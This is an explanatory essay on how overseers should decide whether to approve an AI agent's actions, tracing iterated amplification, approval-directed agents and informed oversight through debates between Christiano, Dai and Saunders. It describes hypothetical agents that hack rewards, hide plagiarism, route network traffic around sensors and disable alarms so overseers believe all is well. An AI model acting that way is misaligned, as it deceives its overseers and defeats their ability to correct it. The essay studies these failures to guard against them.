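# Approving an AI's Action Because It Worked or Because It Is Understood: Which Standard Oversight Needs

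## The overseer's decision and the standards for making it

In AI research, oversight means judging what an AI system does and acting on that judgement. The overseer is a person, sometimes helped by other AI systems. The overseer's approval of an action (an *endorsement*) can serve as permission, as when an agent that manages servers proposes a change and waits for approval. It can also shape the system's later behaviour, because developers use approvals in training. Much of the research on supervising strong AI systems concerns training, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), but once a system is in use, a person often has one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it.

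Either way, the overseer needs a reason to approve. The results may look good, the overseer may expect them to be good, or the overseer may understand why the action works. These reasons mostly lead to the same decision while an AI system does things its overseer could have done unaided, but they lead to different ones when the system proposes something no person would have thought of. Researchers disagree about which reason a safe training method needs. Much of the disagreement concerns *iterated amplification*, the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal that a person with help from the current AI supervise the next one.

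### Ratings, rewards and imitation

A learning system needs a training signal, a measure of how well it is doing. In OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), Christiano and Dario Amodei sort tasks by where that signal can come from. Sometimes a program can compute it, by counting the score in a game of Go or checking that a list is in order. More often a person supplies it, by doing the task or judging the AI's attempt. Some tasks, such as managing every detail of a large computer network's security, are too big for a person to do or judge. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei call these tasks "beyond human scale" in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). A trainer could in principle wait to see how things turn out, but this is slow. For example, a trainer who wants to learn from the long-term health of transit systems gets new data only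 after a ten-year delay.

When a person does the task, the system can learn by imitation. Trainers record what the demonstrator did in each situation and adjust the model until it gives that action a high probability. If a person judges the model's attempts instead, the usual method is reinforcement learning. The model proposes an action *a*, the overseer returns a number *R(a)*, and the training algorithm makes actions with high numbers more likely. Over many rounds, the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever earns the highest average *R*. Because people can't score millions of attempts by hand, developers commonly collect a smaller set of human judgements, train a second model to predict them, and use its predictions as the rewards.

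A good imitator stays close to what its demonstrator would have done, but reinforcement learning can lead a model to actions the overseer would never have taken. The overseer then has to score an unfamiliar action, and any flaw in the score becomes a flaw in the behaviour. Christiano and his co-authors describe a system rewarded for user-reported satisfaction. If it optimizes that measure hard enough, it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. Earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend is called *reward hacking*. The overseer's score matters just as much for an approval-directed agent, which takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate highest.

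### One round of iterated amplification

Iterated amplification is easiest to understand by comparison with AlphaGo Zero, the program with which DeepMind mastered Go in 2017 without records of human games. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) draws the comparison. For any board position, the program computes *p*, a probability for each possible move, and *v*, an estimate of which player will win. It then runs 1,600 steps of tree search, guided by *p* and *v*, and plays the move that comes out best. The search is slow, but it finds better moves than *p* alone. Training then adjusts *p* to predict the move selected by the search. A better *p* makes the next search stronger, which gives *p* a harder target to match, and so on.

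Iterated amplification puts a person and a set of assistants where AlphaGo Zero has tree search. Call the human expert *H* and the current model *X*. Christiano and his co-authors write Amplify<sup>H</sup>(*X*) for *H* working together with several copies of *X*, and in their question-answering version a round goes like this:

1. *Amplify.* *H* receives a question *Q* and thinks of a smaller question that would help. *X* answers it. After a fixed number of such exchanges, *H* writes an answer *A* with all the partial answers at hand.
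2. *Distil.* Trainers fit *X* to the resulting pairs (*Q*, *A*), so that *X* alone quickly gives the answer that *H* and the copies reached slowly.
3. *Repeat.* The improved copies of *X* become *H*'s assistants for the next round.

At first *X* answers at random, so *H* can answer only the questions that need no help. *X* learns to answer those. Then *H* can split slightly harder questions into pieces that *X* can now handle, and *X* learns to answer the harder ones too. For the network, OpenAI suggests splitting the problem into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. These are split further, down to whether one line in a log file is suspicious, so the person never has to take in the whole network.

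Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a graph with 64 vertices. It learned them nearly as well as ordinary training on correct answers did, with about twice the computation per question. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 decompositions from its teacher, whereas ordinary training used tens of millions of examples. But a short hand-written program stood in for *H*, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using protocols for *scalable oversight*, the family of methods that includes iterated amplification, in production.

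The parallel with Go is weaker in one respect, because iterated amplification has no outside rule that determines whether an answer is good. Every game of Go, even a badly played one, has a winner, which ties *p* and *v* to something outside the program. A reader made this point in a comment on Christiano's essay, and the reply conceded that AlphaGo Zero is in that sense better grounded. In iterated amplification, the standard for a good answer is only implicit in how *H* splits questions and combines the answers, so *H*'s judgement has to take the place of the rules of Go.

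The distillation step can also vary, training *X* by either imitation or reward. In the 2018 experiments *X* imitated the amplified overseer, but Christiano et al. expected that many real applications would derive a reward from the amplified overseer and train *X* to maximize it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats imitative and approval-based amplification as separate proposals. Imitation trains *X* to give the answer the overseer would have given, whereas reward may lead *X* to an action that the overseer did not think of and has to judge. The overseer may then have less information about the action than *X* does, which is the problem of *informed oversight*.

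If the loop went on forever, it would end at what Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". HCH is a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that same person would with the same machine to consult. Hubinger describes this as "a massive tree of humans", who pass sub-questions down and answers up. If each person may ask ten questions and the tree stops after ten levels, it contains a little over 1.1 billion people. No one could build it, and imitative amplification would reach it only with unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time. It is still useful as an ideal, because people can ask whether such a tree would be safe and how clever it would be without knowing anything about neural networks. The hope is that it would be safe because all the thinking in it is human. Two of the doubts are that some people in the tree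 might carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and that some problems may be solvable only by a flash of insight that can't be broken into parts.

Much of the argument about standards concerns *competitiveness*, whether a safe method can produce systems about as capable and as cheap as an unsafe one. Hubinger divides this into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead, and performance competitive if the finished system does what people want advanced AI for. An overseer who takes a long time over each rating slows training, and one who rejects good actions makes the system less useful. If safe methods are much less competitive, the most capable systems will tend to come from whoever accepts the most risk. Estimates of how far safe methods fall behind are guesses.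 Under Christiano's essay, one commenter gave a 10% chance that a safe version of iterated amplification (with distillation by supervised learning only) would take OpenAI at most five times as long to reach general AI as the unrestricted route, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. In a 2017 passage quoted in the same discussion, Christiano put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually train benign agents at the state of the art at "perhaps as high as 50%".

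### Three standards, one proposal

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's network defences. The agent proposes replacing the filter rules between the office network and the customer database with four hundred new ones. Some of the new rules delay certain kinds of traffic by a fraction of a second, and others refuse connections that the old rules allowed. Nobody on the security team has seen rules like these. The overseer, who heads the team, can approve or reject the change, and she has several copies of an earlier version of the agent to help her.

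Under **outcome-based endorsement**, she judges the rules by their results. She installs them on a test copy of the network, or on the real one for a month, and compares break-ins, alarms and outages with the month before. If the figures improve and nothing important stops working, she approves the rules, even if she doesn't know how they work.

Under **foresight-based endorsement**, she must decide before any results of this change come in. Her assistants can list the traffic that the rules would block, work out which attacks that would stop, and check which departments would lose a connection they need. She can also rely on precedent if similar changes have turned out well. She approves the change if she herself expects good consequences. If she cannot form an expectation, she rejects it, even if it would have worked.

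Under **understanding-based endorsement**, she looks for the reason the rules work. Her assistants might find that an intruder with a stolen password would copy the database through many short connections, and that the delays slow the copying enough for the existing alarms to catch it. If she can follow this explanation, and can tell which rules produce the effect and when they would stop working, she approves. If every attempt to trace the effect of the four hundred rules fails, she says no, even if the trial was spotless.

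Here is how four versions of the proposal fare:

| What is true of the new rules | Outcome | Foresight | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins fall in the trial. The rules resemble nothing on record and nobody can trace how they work. | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| Break-ins fall in the trial. Eleven similar changes went well before, though nobody knows why that kind of change works. | Accept | Accept | Reject |
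| The overseer can see how the rules would stop a rare kind of attack. No such attack comes during the trial, and the figures do not move. | Reject | Accept | Accept |
| Alarms fall in the trial because the rules route traffic around the sensors that raise alarms. | Accept, if alarms are the measure | Reject if she works out where the traffic will go; accept if she goes by a good precedent | Reject, once she traces the fall to the sensors |

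None of the columns guarantees a good change. An explanation can be convincing but false, and a person may understand exactly why a rule stops an intruder without noticing that it will also stop the payroll run.

The line between outcome and foresight is blurry. An overseer who reasons that similar changes have gone well before is making a forecast from past outcomes, and she may know no more about why they worked than someone who only read the trial log. Similarly, results from the test copy of the network are outcomes, but approving the live change because of them means predicting that the live network will behave like the copy. I will call an approval outcome-based when it rests mainly on observed or tested results of the action itself, and foresight-based when it rests mainly on the overseer's own expectation.

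The three kinds of approval can look identical from outside, since each may consist of one click. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) criticizes many current designs that keep a person "in the loop" because a rule that only asks for approval or rejection is "satisfiable by a human who understands nothing about the output". The paper objects to approving something whose grounds nobody could recover afterwards. It does not object to brief approvals in themselves, since a one-word yes can follow real deliberation. The difference is even harder to see in training, because the learning algorithm receives only the number.

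### What evidence can settle

The early proposals set standards for overseers but don't establish that those standards are right. A theorem applies to a real system only if the system meets its assumptions, which has to be shown separately. Verified discoveries, such as machine-checked proofs, show what an overseer can safely accept on results alone when the check covers everything that matters, but a month's trial on a company network doesn't cover everything that matters. Experiments on people or on models in training mostly need tasks whose right answers the experimenter already knows. Overseers most need help where nobody knows the answer, so applying the experiments' error rates to those cases requires further argument. Records of agents at work avoid this problem but describe only today's agents and approval habits. On methods of supervision such as debate between AI systems or rewards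 for single steps of reasoning, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that it is "premature to rank these methods for production agents", partly because open-ended work often lacks steps that anyone can mark right or wrong.

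## What the early proposals asked overseers to understand

Christiano did not separate the three standards in his early writing. In some passages he wants an overseer who can foresee good consequences, and in others one who can follow the reasons for an action. One short phrase could be read as allowing the overseer to wait and see how things turned out. The differences became explicit only later, in a dispute between Christiano and the researcher Wei Dai.

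### Approval-directed agents

The earliest text is an essay from December 2014, which survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. (Arbital was a website where researchers explained and debated ideas, many of them about AI safety.) Christiano imagines a person, Hugh, and an AI agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In symbols, Arthur chooses the action *a* that maximizes E[*R*(*a*)], where *R*(*a*) is Hugh's rating from 0 to 1 and E is the average over everything Arthur is unsure of. Hugh doesn't have to rate anything or even be present, because Arthur predicts what he would have thought.

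A goal-directed agent, by contrast, picks whatever action best serves its goal, regardless of Hugh's opinion of it. Christiano expected approval-directed agents to fail more gently. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur works half-heartedly, and Hugh soon notices. A goal-directed agent given a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and have a motive to hide the problem.

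The drawback is that Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of its decisions. Christiano's example is chess, where an optimal player should make good moves whether or not Hugh thinks they are good. Suppose the best move is a queen sacrifice that wins the game twenty moves later, and Hugh can't see why it works even after long thought. Arthur won't play it, even if Arthur has worked out the win. This is a foresight standard, and it matches Christiano's instruction that Hugh should rate one action above another if he *expects* it to have better consequences.

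But Christiano also lists resources that Hugh could have in the imagined rating, including powerful computers, many assistants, very long periods of time and "the benefit of hindsight". With hindsight, Hugh would know how the game ended. He would rate the queen sacrifice highly because it won, whether or not he understood it, and Arthur would predict that rating and play the move. Hugh's ability at chess would then hardly limit Arthur, and his endorsement would be outcome-based. Christiano doesn't explain how much of the future the imagined Hugh gets to see.

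Hindsight comes up again in one of Christiano's sketches of how to build Arthur. Arthur learns what approval means from examples, and Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any time, even long afterward. Christiano notes that a clever enough Arthur would eventually learn that "approval" means whatever number Hugh will enter retroactively. He still thinks Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings, because it only picks the action with the highest predicted approval at each step. In this it differs from AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximize its total future reward.

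That reassurance is weaker if Hugh rates an action after seeing its results, because an action that makes the results *look* good to him will score well too. If he rates it only on what he can foresee, Arthur gains nothing from effects Hugh would never have predicted. Christiano concedes in passing that what Hugh says later depends on what Arthur does now, and that he wouldn't want to use the hindsight version when the stakes are high. MONA, a more recent method related to this idea, avoids the problem by keeping later observed results out of the reward.

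### Approving the steps

Christiano had another idea for getting good decisions from an agent that is more able than its overseer. Hugh, the overseer, could rate the small decisions inside the agent Arthur's thinking instead of the final action. In chess, Hugh would rate Arthur's choices about which lines of play to explore. If Arthur makes billions of these choices a second, and the imagined Hugh thinks about each in depth, the whole system can be much smarter than Hugh.

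Rating steps is also meant to protect against Hugh's mistakes. Suppose Hugh would rate some action highly because he misunderstands it. If Arthur searches by any available means for the action Hugh will rate highest, it will tend to find this one. If Arthur takes each step of its reasoning only because Hugh would approve of that step, it should never look for Hugh's errors, since Hugh wouldn't approve of a search for them. Christiano says Arthur should seek "approval for approved reasons".

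An obvious worry is infinite regress. To work out what Hugh would approve, a computer has to move data between registers, and it can't first check whether Hugh would approve of each move. Christiano replies that at the lowest level Arthur follows its program or a rule of thumb that someone chose or some process learned because it tends to produce approved actions. He doesn't settle whether Hugh would judge small steps any better than large ones. If Hugh misjudges small steps as often as large ones, rating the steps only moves his errors to a lower level.

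Christiano suggests that Hugh might approve only those changes in Arthur's thinking that someone can make understandable to him. But he accepts that an agent built from such approved parts may make decisions "too subtle for Hugh to understand", and he calls this a feature. So in 2014 he already accepted an overseer who understands the parts of a decision but not the whole, as in iterated amplification.

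### The bridge

Hugh may also know more than Arthur, and then careless ratings can make Arthur reckless. In Christiano's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the other. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99 for crossing and 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 for waiting. It drives on because the ratings depend only on which action is best, not on how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

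Christiano suggests two ways for Hugh to fix this, and the table puts illustrative numbers on them.

| How Hugh rates | Crossing, bridge holds | Crossing, bridge collapses | Waiting | Expected rating of crossing | Expected rating of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the action that is in fact best, 0 otherwise | 1 | 0 | 0 if the bridge would have held, 1 if not | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| In proportion to how good or bad each outcome is | 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
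| By whether the decision was wise given what Arthur knew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With a rating of 0.999 for waiting, Arthur crosses only if it thinks the chance of a collapse is below 0.1%.

These remedies require different knowledge. To rate outcomes in proportion, Hugh needs to know what each action would lead to. To rate the decision, he needs to know what Arthur believed at the time. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both, and says this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and why. So an overseer who knows how an action will turn out may still find the agent's reasons useful.

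### Act-based agents

In a later essay, also on Arbital, Christiano put approval-directed agents into a wider class of *act-based agents*, along with systems that imitate what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn which action the user would prefer. All of them follow the user's short-term preferences instead of pursuing a long-term goal on the user's behalf. Christiano admits that "short-term" is hard to define. A chess player may prefer to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game or to live a fulfilling life, and nobody has established how far along that list an agent can safely go.

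Act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, which Christiano calls both their fundamental drawback and, in some sense, the reason they are robust. Their users therefore have to be roughly the AI's intellectual peers. He thinks this is less demanding than it sounds, because users can get help from other act-based agents and hand decisions to people they trust. He also thinks it would be fine for a person to need a few days to understand and evaluate a decision the AI made in a few seconds.

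Christiano states the strictest requirement in any of these texts. He writes that the whole process stays "necessarily comprehensible to humans", and that if people can't understand how an action helps them achieve their goals, nobody takes it. Read literally, this is understanding-based endorsement. But the sentence describes a hopeful future, and Christiano remarks that hardly anyone has thought seriously about what such a future would look like, so it is weaker evidence of a rule for raters than its wording suggests.

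Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to the essay. Christiano had argued that an AI needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He also argued that an AI with a rough but reasonable understanding of its user would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulation, and that these habits would correct its remaining mistakes over time. According to Christiano's summary, Yudkowsky feared that the AI would instead learn a simple general rule, such as "the human approves of whatever maximizes expected utility". The AI's version of utility would differ from the human's, and the action that maximized it might be fatal.

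Suppose the agent on the company network has seen the head of security approve many changes, each of which reduced break-ins. It might conclude that she approves of whatever reduces break-ins most, and predict that she would approve of deleting the customer database because intruders would have nothing left to steal. Christiano was "not impressed" by the objection. A person can see at once that this prediction is absurd, so for him the question was whether that is obvious only because people are predicting other people. If a learning system can also notice that the prediction is bad, or at least uncertain, it can stop and ask.

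Ryan Carey, another commenter, made a point that I think is harder to answer. If an AI samples its actions from what people actually do, most of them will be near something acceptable, but if it searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, it will tend to find extreme cases that nobody foresaw, where its predictions are least reliable. A strict overseer doesn't remove this problem, because refusing to approve what she can't understand protects her only if the agent predicts her refusals correctly in unfamiliar cases, or asks her.

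Yudkowsky raised a related issue in another exchange on Arbital. Christiano had described an AI that treats the instruction "paint all the cars pink" as evidence about which steps the user would approve. Because people would reject plans with huge side effects, the agent would learn to avoid them. Yudkowsky worried that nobody could test whether this worked until it was too late, because a toy model may seem to have learned the idea when its test problems are just like its training problems. He also asked how likely disaster would be with a system whose workings "we don't understand on an abstract level". An overseer could understand every action the system proposed and still lack this kind of understanding of the system itself.

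### ALBA and the price of saying no

Christiano's ALBA was a forerunner of iterated amplification. As in iterated amplification, each trained learner helps to oversee a stronger one. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) describes ALBA as a way of bootstrapping reward functions for reinforcement learning. His sample code imports an existing learning algorithm, and he says the key challenge is producing the reward function. He wanted to produce an aligned version of whatever AI systems actually work, which was an early form of the competitiveness requirement.

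That goal conflicts with refusing every action that people can't understand, because developers with a looser standard can still use those actions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. The overseer can approve the design and see whether the consequences are good, or refuse because she doesn't understand it. If she refuses, Christiano says, she is "permanently foreclosing some large space of possible things your AI could do".

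Yudkowsky objected that the plan had "a lot of free variables" of this sort in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (MIRI, May 2018), which covered both ALBA and iterated amplification. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's reply would answer part of it but, Yudkowsky thought, make other difficulties worse. The standard for approval fits this complaint, since a convincing proposal would have to show that a single standard is both safe and competitive.

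### Informed oversight

ALBA also depends on the overseer knowing enough to score what the learner does. Taylor and colleagues at MIRI (2016) listed this problem, called informed oversight, among eight research topics in machine learning. They asked how to train a system to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer assess its performance accurately.

Christiano's own statement of the problem, also from 2016, used plagiarism as its example. An agent is asked to produce original art, and an overseer rates each work. The agent can knowingly copy an obscure picture, while the overseer sees only a good picture. Even if she is a better artist than the agent, she may not recognize the copy, because she doesn't know what the agent looked at. If copies earn high ratings, training will produce a plagiarist. The head of security is in a similar position, with more at stake, if the agent knows that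 its new rules route traffic around the sensors and she sees only the rules.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a more formal version. Agent A produces an output *y* and receives a reward B(*y*) from a smarter overseer, B, who really cares about U(*y*). If B(*y*) is an "efficient" estimate of U(*y*) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict which way the estimate is wrong, then A does best on U by maximizing its reward. But A may have thoughts that B doesn't, in which case it may know where the estimate is wrong.

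One example there uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. Suppose B wants a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. A picks such an input and hands over the output. B can't tell it apart from any other string, but A can prove that it qualifies by revealing the input. Now suppose B wants a string that does *not* come from a short input beginning with 111. A can choose a string at random, which will almost certainly be acceptable, but A has no short way to prove it. A short proof exists only for an unacceptable string, which can be shown to be unacceptable by revealing the forbidden input.

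Plagiarism is like this second task. The agent can show that a picture is a copy by producing the original, but it can't easily show that no original exists. A commenter on the page concluded that the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against an action, which the agent may have no reason to volunteer.

### Rewarding explanations

Christiano considered rewarding the agent for explaining itself. The agent would choose both an action and an explanation, and its reward would be the overseer's rating of the action plus a bonus for how informative the explanation was. In the May 2017 post *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders objected that whenever a good explanation would lower the action's rating, the agent will tend to withhold explanations or choose actions because they are easy to explain.

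A made-up example shows both failures. Suppose an original picture earns 0.6 and a copy that the overseer doesn't recognize earns 0.9. If the agent reveals the source, the copy's rating drops to 0.1 and the explanation earns a bonus of 0.3, for a total of 0.4. So the agent copies and doesn't reveal the source. If the overseer raised the bonus to 0.9, revealing the source would earn a total of 1.0, and the agent would do so. But it would then copy pictures to get the bonus, since an original would still earn only 0.6.

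Saunders proposed changing the timing so that the overseer rates the action before reading its explanation. The overseer uses everything she has learned from earlier explanations and adds a bonus only for information that is new to her. With the original numbers, the first copy with a confession scores 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, more than a copy without one. Once the overseer knows the trick, the next copy gets 0.1 and its explanation gets nothing, so the honest picture scores higher, at 0.6. Saunders makes each action a separate episode in training, so the agent has no incentive to hide a trick now to reuse it later.

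The scheme works only if explanations generalize. If the agent names one painting it copied, that doesn't help the overseer catch the next copy. She needs to learn how to spot that kind of copying, perhaps by looking for signs in a record of the agent's computation. Saunders lists further weaknesses. The agent may find it much harder to learn to explain, because each type of explanation earns a high reward only once. It may also be able to carry out a deceptive strategy before it can explain the strategy well, and until it can, nobody could detect the problem. The scheme also doesn't protect against deceptive actions that no one can explain in a general way.

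In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders tried another way to discourage forbidden actions that the overseer can't recognize by inspection. He had to assume that someone can describe a set of possible advice that always includes at least one piece that would let the overseer detect concealment. He left open how to describe such a set in general and how to estimate the chance of detection.

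## The argument over which standard iterated amplification needs

Wei Dai did not see why informed oversight mattered. In the comments under Christiano's essay *Thoughts on reward engineering*, he asked for an example with higher stakes than whether an AI makes original art. Christiano pointed him to a newer essay about an agent that defends a computer system against attackers. An overseer of that agent can watch every bit that crosses the network and still learn almost nothing, because traffic that looks innocent can do a lot of damage. Dai thought this was a better example but still asked what the problem was. In the argument that followed, which William Saunders joined, Dai and Christiano turned out to have different standards of approval in mind.

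### Reject it or accept it

Dai first suggested that the overseer could give a low rating to any proposed action whose rationale she can't follow. This would limit the agent to her own level, but Dai thought that was fine because later rounds of amplification would raise the level. If that didn't work, the agent could supply an explanation with each action to help her judge it.

Christiano answered with the example of an action, X, that has good consequences for reasons that are hard to discover. An overseer who rejects whatever she doesn't understand won't let the agent take X. After enough rounds she and her assistants might work out why X is good, but by then there will be a more sophisticated action, Y, whose reasons only a still more capable agent could find. He also doubted that explanations would be enough, because the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and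 some of what the agent knows comes from complicated patterns in its training data that a hint can't convey.

Dai replied that he had meant "understand" in a weaker sense, in which the overseer has to see for herself that the action is good but doesn't have to be able to state a reason. On this view, the agent's explanation could simply be that X works and she should look at the record. Christiano answered that if she accepts the argument "well it worked, didn't it?", the agent may again know something she doesn't, such as why an action that looked good wasn't.

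Put together, these replies make a dilemma:

1. Some actions have good consequences for reasons the overseer can't work out when she has to rate them.
2. If she rejects those actions, the trained agent never takes them, and it is less useful than an agent with a laxer overseer.
3. Amplification may not close the gap, because each stronger agent can find actions whose reasons are more obscure still.
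4. If she accepts those actions because their results look good, she gives the same reward to an action that is good and to one that only looks good to her.
5. The agent may know which of the two it is proposing.

Rejecting actions that work but that the overseer doesn't understand makes the method uncompetitive, and accepting them makes it unsafe. Neither Dai nor Christiano presented the argument in this form, and some steps are stronger than others.

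### What rejecting costs

Christiano said it seemed plausible to him that intelligent human behaviour depends heavily on things that work for hard-to-find reasons. Dai later asked for an example of how the strict rule would make a system uncompetitive. In a hypothetical case, the network agent has learned from ten years of logs that several thousand signs, each almost useless alone, together predict a break-in. Delaying a connection when enough of them coincide works, but nobody can explain why in a way a person could check.

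Christiano also stated the first premise without mentioning reasons. If a model trained on historical data could predict that an action will turn out well, and the overseer can't, then the agent has no incentive to use its prediction on her behalf. This version holds even under Dai's weaker reading of "understand", because the overseer doesn't understand that the action is good in either sense of the word.

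The second premise matters only as much as competition does. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that competitive pressure is "in some sense" the only reason there is a problem. He guessed that without it the problem might be a third as large, since people would still want to get rich quickly. In another discussion, Dai raised the same pressure as an objection to Christiano's whole approach, saying its users would always have to worry about competing with an AI whose overseer doesn't care about safety, or which has no overseer. But some uses of AI face less market pressure. In *All of janleike's Comments + Replies*, Jan Leike considered what he took to be Christiano's preference for process-based training, in which people trust an output more because they closely guided the system while it produced it. Leike expected this to sacrifice some competitiveness and perhaps take much more of people's time,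 but he thought a modest loss shouldn't matter much if the AI's job is alignment research. A company that sells its AI's services might find the same loss hard to accept.

The third premise, that amplification may never catch up, is the least secure. Christiano said only that amplification "might not" fix the problem, and Dai pointed out that this seemed to conflict with the usual description of the method. In that description, distillation turns a slow, capable overseer into a faster and less capable agent, so the overseer should not lag behind. Issawiki's *My understanding of how IDA works* (IDA stands for iterated distillation and amplification) also describes the overseer as "always much more capable" than the agent in training.

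Christiano replied that the overseer has to be more capable in a stronger sense, by knowing everything the agent knows. Suppose the overseer and her assistants can answer 95 of 100 questions about a network and the new agent can answer 80. The team is clearly better, but if the agent's 80 include three that the team gets wrong, the agent can propose actions that exploit those three. The agent may have learned these facts through *gradient descent*, the procedure that gradually adjusts a model's parameters over its training data. The overseer can study the same data, but her explicit methods are not guaranteed to extract everything that gradient descent did.

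### Would the overseer do any better on her own?

Dai next proposed that the overseer ask herself how much she would approve of the action if she had come up with it. She would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but the same would happen if she made all the decisions herself.

Christiano disagreed. He argued that people who make sophisticated decisions understand why those decisions work, with two exceptions. They may find a great action by luck, in which case they can also be unlucky. Or they may run a very powerful search, which he thought was scary for the same reason as a powerful agent.

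Choosing a plan by its record becomes riskier as the number of plans searched grows. Suppose, for illustration, that one plan in 10,000 would mislead the network's alarms, and that such plans produce the cleanest records. A person who tries five plans and picks the one with the cleanest record has about a 0.05% chance of picking a misleading one. A search through a million plans will find about a hundred misleading ones, and if it uses the same test, it will pick one of them.

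Dai wondered whether the difference was that an agent might deliberately propose actions whose harm the overseer can't foresee. If so, imitation might avoid the difficulty, since an agent that copies the amplified overseer has no reason to look for actions that would fool her. Saunders gave two reasons for using rewards anyway. With limited computing power, it may be much easier to find an action the overseer approves of than to imitate her, and a method built on reinforcement learning can use other researchers' advances in it. He also thought imitation might not be safe. If the system being copied runs a large search and finds a solution that only looks good, the distilled agent learns to produce that solution with much less computation. To do that, the agent must have learned some facts about the solution that might have let the overseer recognize it as bad.

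Christiano agreed with Saunders that the point of using rewards was competitiveness. Dai was not convinced. As he understood it, people choose reinforcement learning because they have no demonstrations, because ratings take fewer resources to produce than demonstrations, or because they want to outdo the demonstrator. In iterated amplification, the amplified overseer can already demonstrate at the level the agent is meant to reach. Saunders's first reason partly answers Dai, since it is in effect that ratings take fewer resources here too. But if imitation were nearly as good, the fourth premise would be much weaker, and Christiano said that nobody needs to worry about reinforcement learning if it adds no value.

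### The disabled alarm

Dai asked for a story in which the agent deliberately causes trouble. In Christiano's example, he wants an AI to protect him from attack, and he gives it a high reward when he appears not to have been attacked. The AI searches for actions that will lead him to conclude that he is safe, so it undermines the mechanisms he would use to detect an attack and doesn't protect him. The reward he set up is enough to cause this, even if the AI has no malice. Christiano added that the same could happen if he wanted to gain resources, since the agent could convince him that he had plenty when he had none.

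This story cleared up much of the misunderstanding. Dai had assumed that the overseer followed the foresight rule from Christiano's essay on approval-directed agents. Christiano conceded that the discussion had mixed up several proposals. Sometimes he had been explaining why foresight-based endorsement isn't competitive, and sometimes why the obvious remedy, rewarding good results, isn't safe, which is the problem the disabled alarm illustrates.

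But foresight doesn't remove the danger completely, because a forecast can itself rest on past successes. If those only looked like successes because the alarms failed, the overseer's forecast will be wrong in the same way. Christiano thought this kind of reasoning too important to leave out, and he accepted that it brings back the same risks even for an overseer who never waits for results.

Dai then used this to challenge Christiano's claim that people understand their own decisions. A person with an imperfect detector might try various ways to protect a network. If one of them happened to make the detector report "no attack" during an attack, the person would use it much more, with no deception or AI involved. If careful people also reason from past success, they don't always know why their decisions work.

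Dai is right that the strict reading of "understand" is stricter than ordinary human practice. But a trained agent may still add risk. The person in his example found the misleading method by chance, while training on results systematically favours misleading methods whenever they score better than honest ones.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano proposed improving the overseer until the fifth premise no longer matters. In this discussion, he defined informed oversight as the ability to figure out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. If the overseer can do this, the agent can't raise its rating with an action it knows is bad. Christiano described informed oversight as a necessary component of iterated amplification. The formal theory of such an overseer is an attempt to define when one reasoner is better informed than another.

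This requirement differs from all three standards because it depends on what the agent knows. Suppose the agent has tried a filter rule on a thousand test networks and knows only that the rule worked on all of them. An overseer with the same test record can approve the rule on results alone, since the agent has no further knowledge to hide. If the agent also knows that the test networks lacked a payroll system, the overseer has to know that too. Foresight is the closest of the three standards, because Christiano wants the overseer to be able to anticipate whatever consequences the agent can.

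The overseer who has to know all this is the whole team, and the person in it may know very little. According to Issawiki, in later rounds a team of earlier models does nearly all the rating and only occasionally asks the person about preferences, such as whether he likes chocolate. Issawiki describes the process as mostly serving the person's interests and the AI as competitive, even though the person "doesn't have a clue what is going on". Christiano has also said that an unaided human won't be able to understand what the AI is doing at all. So iterated amplification doesn't provide a person who endorses the AI's actions because he understands them, though the most hopeful passages in Christiano's early essays seemed to promise this.

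Letting the overseer see everything may not be enough. Dai argued that in iterated amplification she sees whatever the agent sees and has more computing power. But Arbital's page on informed oversight gives an objection to a similar idea, showing the overseer the agent's thought processes: she would have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built to use them, and a solution that assumed less would be better.

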